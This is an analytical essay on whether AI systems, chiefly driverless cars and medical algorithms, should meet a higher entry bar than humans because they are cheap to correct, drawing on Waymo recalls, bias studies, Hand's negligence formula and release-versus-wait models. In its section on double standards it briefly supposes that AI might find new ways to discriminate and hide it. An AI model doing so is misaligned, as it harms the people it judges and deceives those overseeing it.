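# Should AI Agents Be Held to Stricter Standards Than Humans Because They Can Be Corrected?

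## What is being asked, and of whom

A driver who misjudges a junction makes one mistake in one car, and any lesson from it reaches only that driver. A driving program that misjudges the junction does so in every car that runs it, until the developer changes the program in all of them with a single update.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, faced a similar problem in the autumn of 2026. Its cars would stop when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to, but they might not stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) connected the recall with a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until an obstruction briefly hid the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of affected vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire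 fleet. The recall consisted of a software update, so no car had to go back to a workshop. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

Some people argue from this difference that an AI system should have to perform better than the people it replaces, because its faults are easy to fix and fixing one copy fixes them all. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, supported the factual part of this argument with two studies of racial discrimination. One concerned job applicants named Jamal and Brendan with near-identical résumés, and the other concerned an algorithm that health systems used in deciding on patients' care. Training people out of implicit bias seemed to have a modest effect at best, whereas Mullainathan's team and the algorithm's manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would fix the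 algorithm. To justify a stricter standard, the argument also needs a claim about what anyone may reasonably demand of a thing because it is easy to fix.

Critics have three main objections. First, the ease of correcting AI agents may be a reason to correct them promptly, but not to demand better performance from the start. Second, corrections fail or cause new problems more often than proponents assume. Third, if a system that already outperforms people is held back until it meets a stricter standard, people will keep making mistakes it would have avoided.

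### The terms

Correctability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably people can find and change a system's faulty behaviour. A system can have one of these qualities without the others. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove on. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo estimated that 100% of 3,791 vehicles had the fault. It had restricted all of them on the day of the incident, but was still working on the fix when it filed the report in May.

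The human baseline is the error or harm rate of the people who would otherwise do the same task under the same conditions. The entry bar is the level of performance a system must show before anyone may use it. Developers and regulators can set the bar above, at, or below the human baseline. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND commentary by the information scientist Nidhi Kalra, considered all three options. The lowest bar, "not quite there," would admit cars somewhat worse than human drivers in the hope that early use would improve them faster.

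A duty to correct applies once a system has met the entry bar and is in use. It requires finding and fixing faults, and restricting the system until the fix is ready. A good record does not remove this duty. *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop fully for school buses. In the same statement, Waymo cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. The duty had legal force in the flood case, where NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the company still had to file a description of the final remedy.

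The net harm of waiting is the harm that a withheld system would have prevented minus the harm it would have caused. Kalra's commentary illustrates the stakes on the roads, where crashes in the United States were then killing about 30,000 people a year and injuring more than 2 million, mostly because of human error.

### How a system changes after release

Most of the systems at issue are learned, meaning that developers run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its outputs match examples or score well on some measure. Nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line, so when it makes a mistake there is usually no faulty line to delete. Developers can respond in roughly four ways.

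The developer can retrain the system by gathering cases like the one that went wrong, training it further on them, testing the result, and copying the new numbers to every instance. With luck, the change carries over to similar cases that nobody collected. But the same numbers also produce the rest of the system's behaviour, so an adjustment aimed at one junction can change what the car does at another. A fault that an update introduces into behaviour that worked before is called a regression.

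They can also write a rule by hand, such as "do not enter a lane that the map marks as closed," and put it around the learned part. ("Software update" means either kind of change.) Such a rule is easy to read and test, but it covers only what its author thought of, and the closed-lane rule does nothing when the map is out of date.

Reverting to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy when a recent update caused the problem, provided that the developer kept that version and it still works with the systems around it. Reverting also removes whatever the update improved, and it doesn't help if the earlier version had the same fault.

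Finally, the developer can leave the system as it is and narrow where or when it operates. Waymo did this after the flood, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. These restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter flood water, but no better at judging it.

A company may restrict a system while it prepares a repair. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo first limited freeway driving and then updated the software. The repair depends on diagnosing the fault, which can be difficult. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for cars driving at speed into construction zones: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The two look identical from the roadside, and fixing one might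 well leave the other in place.

### What "stricter" can mean

People who want stricter standards for AI can want quite different things, and correctability does not support them all equally well.

The most familiar demand is that AI agents make fewer errors than humans before they are put into use. A driverless car, for example, would need to have fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, perhaps far fewer, before it could carry passengers.

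Another demand is for less tolerance of repeated errors. California's treatment of Waymo's freeway driving is a fair example. After the construction-zone update, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred the cars from freeways. Rivers reported that the department gave "recurring incursions" into active construction zones as the reason. Repeating the same mistake counted against Waymo more than the number of mistakes did.

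Human drivers face something similar, since most licensing systems treat repeat offenders more harshly than first offenders. But if eleven different people had driven into closed lanes that autumn, each would have had a first offence. Eleven cars running one program look much more like a single driver with eleven offences, and treating them that way seems right if the developer could have corrected the fault after the first few. The fact that the cars run on software isn't enough to show that it could have.

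"Stricter" can also mean a heavier burden of proof. A teenager gets a licence after a short test, and the authorities presume competence from then on. For driverless cars, the United Nations' draft international regulation would require an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods, a system for monitoring safety in service, and a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, describes these requirements alongside a performance standard that refers only to competent and careful human drivers. A regulator can therefore require much more evidence for a driverless car than for a human driver without requiring the car to drive better than a competent and careful human.

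The burden of proof can still exclude a system that is good enough. RAND calculates that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A car twice as safe as the average driver might fail that test for years only because it has not driven far enough.

### Which humans?

"Better than a human" is not a standard until someone says which human. Three candidates come up again and again.

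Most statistics describe the average human. On the road, that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The careful and competent human is an idealised person without those failings. British law uses this standard. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The best available human is the top performer one could actually get for the task or, in a version some respondents put to the British government, the safest few per cent of drivers.

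A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. Suppose that in every 10 million miles, average drivers have 20 injury crashes, careful and competent drivers have 12, the safest tenth of drivers have 6, and a driverless system has 9. The system has less than half as many crashes as average drivers and fewer than careful and competent drivers, but 50% more than the safest tenth. Now suppose it would take over 100 million miles a year from average drivers. Those miles would then involve 90 injury crashes instead of 200. If a regulator kept the system off the road until it matched the safest tenth, average drivers would keep driving those miles, and there would be 110 more injury crashes a year.

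The machine should be compared with the care available to the patient. If the patient could see an excellent specialist this afternoon, that specialist is the right comparison. If the specialist has a four-month waiting list, the right comparison is whoever would see the patient in the meantime, or no care at all if nobody would.

The "careful and competent driver" standard is a somewhat vague compromise. When the Department for Transport asked for views in 2025, some respondents thought it too low for machines with such capabilities, while others valued it because it was already higher than the average driver. The department proposed to keep it, arguing that nobody had defined or could measure a higher standard, and that a higher bar would delay the safety benefits. The Dutch vehicle authority has been considering a stricter reading, which would require a driver good enough to be admitted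 to the training programme for driving examiners, some way above the ordinary good driver. Britain has not settled the matter either. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's note, gave 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses to the ten draft principles.

All these baselines share a weakness because each combines different kinds of error into a single rate. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Yet nearly any human driver, average or not, knows to stay put when a police officer signals to stop. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the difficulty of such situations to the fact that driving depends on social behaviour as well as rules, including waves, nods and improvised order. A system can have a much better overall rate than humans and still do worse at one task, and the people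 most exposed to that task, such as road workers, may reasonably care more about it than about the overall rate.

### Who has to meet the standard

To speak of holding an AI system to a standard is shorthand. The system pays no fine and loses no licence. As Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and automated decision making* (2023) puts it, automated decision systems "cannot themselves be held accountable for their decisions", which leaves the question of which people can. (Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, takes nearly the opposite line, but the point there is that owners can watch and replace a computer in ways they could never treat an employee.)

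Three parties share the work. The developer builds the system and is usually the only one able to retrain it. The operator decides where and for how long to use it, and is often the first to see it fail. The regulator sets the standard the system must meet before it is used, monitors it afterwards, and can order restrictions. Under the British scheme, conditions of authorisation can require the company behind a self-driving car to keep its software up to date and share what it learns from incidents. A licensed operator is responsible for problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board, and the transport secretary must report every year on the performance of the whole fleet. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, another law firm's note, the Act shifts responsibility away from drivers while the car is driving itself.

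How easily an AI agent can be corrected depends as much on how these roles are divided among organizations as on the software. Waymo develops its driving system, owns every car that runs it and operates the service, so it could restrict 3,791 vehicles in a day without asking anyone. A developer that sells to hundreds of hospitals may have a fix ready and still have to wait for each hospital to install it.

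That is one reason to test the argument on more than one technology. Driverless cars fit it best, because they run in large fleets under central control and the human baseline comes from decades of police and insurance records. In medical AI (software that reads scans, flags illness or helps to allocate care), the human baseline is a clinician whose error rate is often uncertain, and the harm from a wrong answer may take months to show. The third case is AI agents, which act in the world or on computers rather than only giving answers. A driverless car is an agent in this broad sense, but the harder examples write and run code, send messages or move money on someone's behalf. Their tasks vary so much that it is often unclear which human to compare them with, and correcting the agent afterwards does not restore a deleted file or return a payment.

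## The argument from cheap correction

The case for a stricter standard starts from a fact about software and ends with a demand on the people who release it. Several steps lie between, and writers who defend one of them don't always accept the others. In full, the argument runs:

1. When an AI system makes a mistake, its developer can find and change the faulty behaviour cheaply, and one change reaches every copy. Anyone who wants to correct people has to teach them one at a time, and the teaching often fails.
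2. Whoever can prevent a harm more cheaply ought to do more to prevent it.
3. So the developers of AI systems ought to do more to prevent mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work.
4. Anyone who ought to do more to prevent mistakes should have to show better performance before starting.
5. So an AI system should have to meet an entry bar above the human baseline.

The argument's opening claim is about technology and may be true of only some systems. The principle that cheap prevention creates a greater duty has a long history in accident law. The demand that AI agents perform better before they start work gets much less attention than it needs. Mullainathan and Masley both stress how easily people can correct computers, but neither makes that demand.

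### What the two essays infer

In the résumé study, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand faxed fictitious applications, half of them under distinctively black names, to employers who had advertised jobs, then waited months for calls. Applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks. But this was an average, so it didn't show which firms were at fault.

In the health-care study, Mullainathan's team could test the algorithm without such a disguise, by running it on patients' records and comparing black and white patients with the same risk score. Health systems used these scores to offer extra help to the sickest patients. Mullainathan (2019) reported in a conference talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, that at the score where patients qualified automatically for that help, black patients had about 28% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The cause was the developer's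 single choice to train the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. This produced the gap because American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones.

The team contacted the manufacturer without much hope. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and developed an adjusted version that cut the gap by about 84%. That would leave roughly 7,700 of the 48,000 excess chronic conditions among black patients.

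Mullainathan infers from this contrast that discrimination by algorithms is easier to discover and fix than discrimination by people, provided that the right regulation exists. He wants developers to store the data they use to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine it. He does not ask that an algorithm be fairer than human decision-makers before it is used. If anything, an example in his talk counts against such a requirement. Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm because it was sexist. As Mullainathan understood it from news reports, the algorithm had learned to predict what Amazon's own recruiters would do with a résumé, so scrapping it left the sexist process in place.

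The health-care case was also about as favourable to correction as a real case could be, because the researchers could trace the fault to one choice and the manufacturer was willing to change it. Even so, the algorithm was already affecting about 100 million people when outsiders with unusual access pointed out the problem. A fault that is easy to fix can persist because nobody has looked for it. Installing the fix can also be expensive. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment* warns that updates to health software can be costly or even unaffordable, and that poorer organisations may keep using outdated versions.

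Masley objects to the popular slogan "A computer can never be held accountable." He takes people who repeat it to mean that nobody can shame or punish a computer. He argues that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and that it often fails, since many people behave just as badly afterwards. A computer's owner can change its behaviour directly, without punishment. Masley's example is a Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Everyone knew which company to complain to, and bad publicity gave that company a reason to improve its cars. He estimates that human drivers run over animals 75 to 150 times as often per mile as Waymo cars do, and many of them drive away before anyone can read the number plate.

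Masley concludes that people already hold computers to much higher standards of accountability than humans, and should continue to. These standards govern how closely people investigate a mistake and how thoroughly they change the system afterward. They don't set a requirement that a system must meet before it can be used, and Masley clearly supports letting self-driving cars on the road.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, come closer to the full argument. Designers can change an algorithm more easily than anyone can change a brain. They argue that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, and that the added responsibility calls for higher standards by default. They illustrate the importance of design with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The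 plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. A designer who had anticipated a bad reading could have made the system more robust.

Their conclusion is about transparency, meaning how well people can explain a decision, rather than error rates. They also allow other considerations to override the default, for instance when it would keep a powerful but opaque system from producing a breakthrough. Their premise that "we can design algorithms the way we like them to be" fits the Boeing software, which engineers specified, better than it fits a learned system.

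### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known statement of the principle that people have a duty to prevent harm that is easy to prevent comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had been working on the lines between the barges. It drifted against a tanker, the tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had left the day before, so nobody was there to notice the leak.

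In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Hand (1947) considered whether a barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He made the answer depend on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would result, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. In other words, people owe a precaution when its burden is less than the harm they could expect it to prevent.

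Suppose a driver tends to misjudge a certain kind of junction, and a $500 course would prevent $100 of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, nobody has a duty to pay for the course, because it costs five times as much as the harm it would prevent. Suppose instead that 3,000 driverless cars have the same fault, and a $100,000 update would prevent $100 of expected harm in each. The developer has a duty to make the update, even though it costs 200 times as much as the course, because it would prevent $300,000 of expected harm. The update would break even with a fleet of 1,000 cars.

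The same rule produces both answers because the developer and the driver face different costs. The update costs about $33 per car, while the course costs $500 per driver. Sending 3,000 human drivers on the course would cost $1.5 million and prevent the same $300,000 of harm.

Burdens other than money also count. "The barge must not be the bargee's prison," Hand wrote, and a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. Much of the burden of correcting human error is of this kind. Drivers have jobs, privacy and a claim to be left alone, and a regulator who wants to retrain them has to count what retraining would take from them.

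Hand's formula needs two more costs before it fits software: the harm from any regression, and the good that is lost if the developer or a regulator withdraws the system during the repair. On the fuller test, a developer owes a correction when

N × h > C + (p × R) + W

Here N is the number of copies, and h is the expected harm the correction prevents in each copy. C is the cost of making and distributing the correction, p is the chance of a regression, and R is the harm a regression would do across all copies. W is the cost of waiting if someone withholds the system in the meantime. The value of h must allow for the chance that the fix won't work. If the junction update had only an even chance of curing the fault, it would prevent $50 of expected harm per car instead of $100.

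Now suppose the update has a 30% chance of introducing a regression that would do $1 million of harm across the fleet. That adds $300,000 of expected harm, which is more than the net benefit the update seemed to offer.

| Correction | Harm prevented | Cost of the correction | Expected harm from regressions | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 course for one driver | $100 | $500 | $0 | −$400 |
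| Update for 3,000 cars | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 | +$200,000 |
| Same update with a 30% chance of a $1 million regression | $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Same update after $50,000 of testing, which cuts the chance to 5% | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | +$100,000 |

Any chance of regression above 20% reverses the result. A larger fleet wouldn't help, because the copying that spreads the fix also spreads the regression. A $1 million regression across 3,000 cars comes to about $333 per car, and a 30% chance of that is $100, which equals the harm that the update prevents. At those odds, the update doesn't reduce expected harm in a fleet of any size, and the developer has still paid for it. Testing can make the update worthwhile by lowering the chance of regression, so the developer's duty is to test and then release. Developers can't assume that regressions are rare without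 evidence of how often real updates cause them.

The cost of waiting, W, depends on whether the cars stay on the road while the update is prepared. Suppose that the 3,000 cars, even with their fault, each prevent $40 of harm per month compared with the human drivers who would replace them. Taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would then cost $120,000, turning the tested update's gain of $100,000 into a loss of $20,000. That loss is a reason to prepare the update while the cars keep running, or to keep them away only from the junctions they misjudge, rather than to abandon the update. If the fault were so serious that the cars did more harm than human drivers, W would be negative, and withdrawing the cars would add to the plan's gain.

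These sums add up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes a cheap system that diagnoses gastric cancer slightly less accurately than clinicians but frees money for treating broken ankles. A utilitarian would accept the system if the total benefit were greater. Under many other moral theories, small gains for a large number of people would not outweigh grave harm to a few. An update that spared thousands of passengers a jolt but put a few cyclists at greater risk of death would raise the same problem, even if its total benefit exceeded its total harm.

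### Legal parallels

Negligence is usually judged by what a reasonable person would have done, but people with unusual skill or knowledge are expected to use it. A racing driver who loses control on a wet road isn't excused just because an ordinary driver would have too. This is a fair precedent for holding a system to a stricter standard if it already sees further or reacts faster than people do. But being easy to correct is a different quality. A trainee surgeon who learns twice as fast as the other trainees doesn't have to operate better than they do on the first day.

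In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) are generally sceptical of stricter standards for machines, but they make a similar allowance for superior ability. They write that a double standard "would probably be justified" if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They base this on the claim that, efficiency aside, there would be little point in using tools that were no better than people, not on how easily a developer could change those tools.

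Product liability law offers another parallel. In much of the United States, a plaintiff who blames a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. A cheap software fix could count as that alternative, but only if it was available when the manufacturer sold the product. Engineers who write a patch after a crash may not have known about the fix before then. Federal courts also don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, partly because allowing this would discourage manufacturers from making repairs.

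A company that can change a car's software every month hasn't finished designing the car when it sells it. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, a study of cars that share the driving with a human, Robertson (2024) recommends that the law recognise the company's continuing involvement and encourage regular updates. Updates also need care. Robertson notes that Tesla had to recall a version of its driving software because it triggered emergency braking when there was nothing to brake for.

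Robertson also draws on the economic principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which places liability on whoever can best prevent or limit a harm. When a whole fleet shares a fault, that is nearly always the developer. Wansley (2021) applies the idea very broadly in *The End of Accidents*, proposing that driverless-car companies be liable for every crash in which their cars touch another vehicle, a person or property, even if the other driver was negligent. The companies would then have reason to treat crashes as "engineering problems to be solved" and to make every safety investment worth its cost.

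Wansley's rule is very strict, but it puts a price on crashes rather than setting a level of performance that a car must reach before it may drive. Liability can still keep a bad system off the road in practice. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, expected that driverless cars that crashed more often or more severely than ordinary cars would not be legally viable for widespread use. That amounts to requiring driverless cars to be as safe as human-driven cars, but no safer, before they are widely used.

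### Blame as a way of changing conduct

Among moral theories, the argument is closest to the view that blame is a tool for changing what people do. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible for an act means asking whose motives punishment would have to influence to prevent such acts. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, gave the example in 1961 of a schoolboy who hasn't done his homework. Blaming the boy is useful if he is lazy, because a threat may get the work done next time, but useless if he isn't able to do the work. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* reports a similar view from the legal scholar Peter Cane, that responsibility for preventing future harm matters as much as accountability for past harm.

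On such a theory, an AI system seems an ideal candidate for strict treatment, because corrections change its behaviour so readily. Applied to people, though, the theory has the awkward implication that blame is appropriate for a remorseful first offender who would respond to a mild rebuke, but not for a hardened offender whom nothing will change. Some philosophers wouldn't call the forward-looking response blame at all. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* reserves the word for burdens that are appropriate just because of what a person did, regardless of any good the burdens may do.

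P. F. Strawson's objection, from his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, is more basic. He thought that holding people responsible belongs with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people take towards those they treat as fellow participants in a relationship. Someone who sees another person only as a case to manage or treat has given up those attitudes for what Strawson called the objective attitude. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* quotes his description of the loss: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him."

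The objective attitude seems suitable for a driving program. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* suggests that people would probably see no purpose in blaming or punishing even a robot that had caused a mass killing, and would hold the humans behind it responsible where possible. So Strawson's objection doesn't affect the practical case for correcting AI systems, but it does weaken the comparison with people. Society doesn't set the standard for human drivers by how easily each of them learns, and a program's ability to "learn" more easily can't by itself show that its standard should be higher. Ordinary blame still has a place, because others may fairly resent a developer who knew about a fault and ignored it.

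### The charge of a double standard

Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in 2019 that holding algorithms to a higher standard than human decisions implies that algorithms are "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous." He feared that this stigma would discourage people from using AI and so reduce its benefits. The argument from cheap correction doesn't depend on that implication, because even if a system were far more trustworthy than any human, its developer would still be obliged to make the fixes that were worth their cost.

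Zerilli and colleagues make a more careful argument that standards of transparency should depend on what is at stake in a decision, not on whether a human or a machine makes it. People are opaque too, they point out, and the reasons they give for their decisions often don't match the process that produced them. They apply the same thinking to diagnostic software that falls behind medical knowledge. Requiring developers to upgrade it places no special burden on machines, because doctors, lawyers and tax agents already have to keep up to date through continuing education.

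The comparison works well as a defence of the duty to correct. Both rules exist to keep practice in line with current knowledge, and Hand's formula explains why they differ in detail. A regulator might reasonably require a software upgrade every month, but sending every doctor on a course that often would leave clinics short of doctors. The comparison does not support a higher entry standard, however, since nobody holds newly qualified doctors to a higher standard on the ground that they will attend courses later.

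In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, a 2024 reply, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles the matter. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same across people, so others know roughly what to expect. AI systems differ in their data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's extreme example is the fear that a machine might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do. A more everyday worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. The health-care algorithm is a modest example, since it disadvantaged black patients through a prediction about money.

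Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency, and that this is not a double standard because any humans as varied and changeable as AI systems would have to meet it too. This is a good answer to Zerilli and colleagues, but it fits uneasily with the argument from cheap correction. On Hill's account, AI is hard to predict partly because it changes rapidly, and every retraining is a rapid change. Hill allows that the difference from humans might disappear if there were one slowly changing kind of AI that people had observed for a long time. But a developer who corrects a system often makes past observations of it less useful, and then needs new evidence of how it behaves.

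Comparing costs can also justify a lower standard. Mainz and colleagues argue that a hospital may sometimes use a medical AI system that is slightly less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available. If the system is much cheaper, the savings can pay for other patients' treatment. If it detects a deadly disease much earlier, it may do more good than a more accurate diagnosis that comes too late. They don't claim that these benefits always outweigh the loss of accuracy. But anyone who treats cheap correction as a reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard must also count cheap or fast operation as a reason to relax it.

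### The incentive to build systems that nobody can fix

If regulators demanded more of systems that are easy to correct, developers could avoid the stricter rules by making their systems harder to correct. They could keep no logs, sell copies outright instead of running them centrally, or provide no way to update them. Organisations could also avoid the rules by leaving decisions to people. Mullainathan remarks that if he wanted to discriminate, and the law made him store every input to an algorithm, he would start by not using one.

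Experience with medical devices makes the worry plausible. In the European Union, a significant change to a device's algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the product meets legal requirements. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* warns that gaps in the rules for systems that keep learning may lead manufacturers to freeze their models. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* likewise links the cost of re-certification to "frozen AI." These cases are only indirect evidence, because the burden falls on each change rather than on the ability to make changes. But they do suggest that manufacturers will give up the ability to correct a product when using it costs too much.

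The best reply is to base the duty on what the developer could reasonably have built. Suppose that equipping 3,000 cars to receive updates would cost $50 per car, or $150,000 in all, and would allow three updates over the cars' lifetime, each with a net gain of $200,000. A developer who left out the equipment would save $150,000 but lose $600,000 in benefits to everyone. Under Hand's formula, leaving it out is a failure of care, and the developer can't then use the impossibility of fixing the cars as a defense. Wansley's rule has a similar effect, because a company that pays for every crash, whether or not it could have fixed the cause, only increases what it owes by making repairs difficult.

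It would also be a mistake to set a lenient standard for systems that nobody can correct, because their faults will last for as long as people use them. Whoever approves them therefore needs to be surer at the start. A company that sells a car it can't update has more reason to test it thoroughly beforehand than a company that can send out a repair overnight. This is a serious problem for any rule that raises the bar for approval as correction gets easier, because it would set the lowest bar for the systems whose mistakes are hardest to undo.

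### If the system has interests of its own

Retraining would be a greater burden if it harmed the system. Masley observes that performing neurosurgery on everyone who behaved badly might work much better than punishing them, but that people would see it as "deeply evil and totalitarian." People routinely do the equivalent to computers without qualms because they assume that nothing done to a computer matters to it. There is no agreed evidence that it does matter to any present system. If it mattered to some future one, the test would have to include the harm as well as the money spent on engineers and computing time, and someone would have to decide whether changing 3,000 copies harmed one individual or 3,000. The harm wouldn't necessarily justify leaving a dangerous fault uncorrected, just as the bargee's need to go ashore didn't excuse his absence throughout the next working day.

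## Does correctability raise the entry bar or the duty to fix?

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that decides which patients doctors see first. If the hospital can switch the program off within the hour, trying it is less risky than if the hospital had dismissed its triage nurses and signed a ten-year contract, so it can reasonably start on weaker evidence. But if the program turns out to be faulty, being able to switch it off so easily makes leaving it running harder to excuse.

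Correctability can therefore lower the entry bar while making the duty to correct stricter, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion of the argument from easy correction. A simple model shows when the entry bar falls and by how much.

### Release now or wait a year

A regulator is deciding whether to allow a driving system on the roads. A newer system will replace it two years from now. With probability q, it would prevent b injuries a year compared with the human drivers it would replace. Otherwise, it would cause c extra injuries a year. The regulator can release the system now or keep it off the road for a year of testing, after which everyone will know whether it is safer than human drivers.

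If the regulator waits, it will release only a good system, and only for the second year. The expected benefit is qb.

If the regulator releases the system now and can withdraw it after a year, a good system provides two years of benefit and a bad one does one year of harm. The expected benefit is 2qb − (1 − q)c. That is better than waiting when

q > c / (b + c)

If the regulator releases the system now and can't withdraw it, a bad system does two years of harm. The expected benefit is 2qb − 2(1 − q)c, which is better than waiting when

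q > 2c / (b + 2c)

When b and c are equal, a regulator that can withdraw the system should release it if the chance that it is better than human drivers is above 1/2. If the regulator can't withdraw it, the threshold rises to 2/3.

If b and c are both 100 injuries a year and q is 0.6, waiting would prevent 60 injuries on average. Releasing the system now would prevent 80 if the regulator can withdraw it, and 40 if it can't. On the same evidence, then, the regulator should release the system only if it can later withdraw it.

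In this model, the regulator wants a system that beats human drivers whether or not it can be corrected. If it can be corrected, the regulator doesn't need to be as sure that it meets that standard. Correctability still gives no reason to accept a system known to be worse than people.

### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to change course. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land. A planner who dams a valley this year can't restore it if people later come to value it more, whereas waiting leaves the option of building the dam next year. A planner who ignores the information still to come will overvalue the dam. Claude Henry called this the irreversibility effect in the same year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too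 often.

In the driving example, being able to withdraw the system prevents an expected 40 injuries. This is the 0.4 chance that the system is bad multiplied by the 100 injuries a bad system would cause in its second year.

People often cite option value as a reason to delay a new technology, which makes sense if release is irreversible. But a regulator that can withdraw a system keeps its options open whether it releases the system or waits. By the second year, everyone will know whether the system is good, so that year will go the same way whichever the regulator chose. The regulator should therefore consider only the first year, and release the system if it expects more benefit than harm in that year.

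### When only use can reveal the fault

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whatever the planner did. But some faults in AI systems don't show up in testing, however long it lasts. For example, a test track may never produce a moment when a passing obstruction hides a police officer who has just told the car to stop.

Suppose the regulator would learn nothing by waiting a year. It would then face the same decision, with a year of possible benefit lost. So the alternative to releasing the system now is never releasing it, which has a value of zero. Releasing the system is worthwhile if 2qb − (1 − q)c > 0 when the regulator can withdraw it, and if 2qb − 2(1 − q)c > 0 when it can't. If b and c are equal, the thresholds for q fall to 1/3 and 1/2, respectively.

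| What reveals whether the system is good | Can the regulator withdraw it? | Release now if q is above | When b = c | When c = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of testing | Yes | c / (b + c) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| A year of testing | No | 2c / (b + 2c) | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| Only a year of use | Yes | c / (2b + c) | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Only a year of use | No | c / (b + c) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Under the 1/3 threshold, a regulator can approve a system that it expects to increase injuries at first. If q is 0.4 and b and c are both 100, the regulator should expect 20 extra injuries in the first year. It accepts them because it expects to prevent 40 in the second, when only a good system will still be on the road. Kalra's "not quite there" bar for driverless cars relies on a similar trade-off.

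A smaller trial can make the trade much better. If the regulator releases the system to a tenth of the fleet and learns just as much, it should expect only 2 extra injuries in the first year and still prevent 40 in the second. This is the main attraction of staged release, but a tenth of the fleet may not reveal as much as the whole fleet would. The Department for Transport expects early deployments in Britain to be too small and too local to show whether cars meet a numerical safety target.

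Repair lowers the threshold further than withdrawal does, because it turns a bad system into a good one. If the fault shows up only in use, and the developer has a 50% chance of fixing a bad system in time for the second year, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The regulator would then release a system even if it was almost four times as likely to be worse than human drivers as to be better. Few people would accept that conclusion, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

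### Once the fault is known

A regulator that released the system when q was 0.6 made a reasonable bet, even if the system turned out to be bad and caused 100 extra injuries in its first year. If it stays on the road unrepaired for another year, it will cause another 100, and nobody can still plead uncertainty. Withdrawing it would avoid those injuries. Repairing it would avoid them too and prevent 100 more that human drivers would have caused, so refusing a cheap repair would be very hard to justify under Hand's formula.

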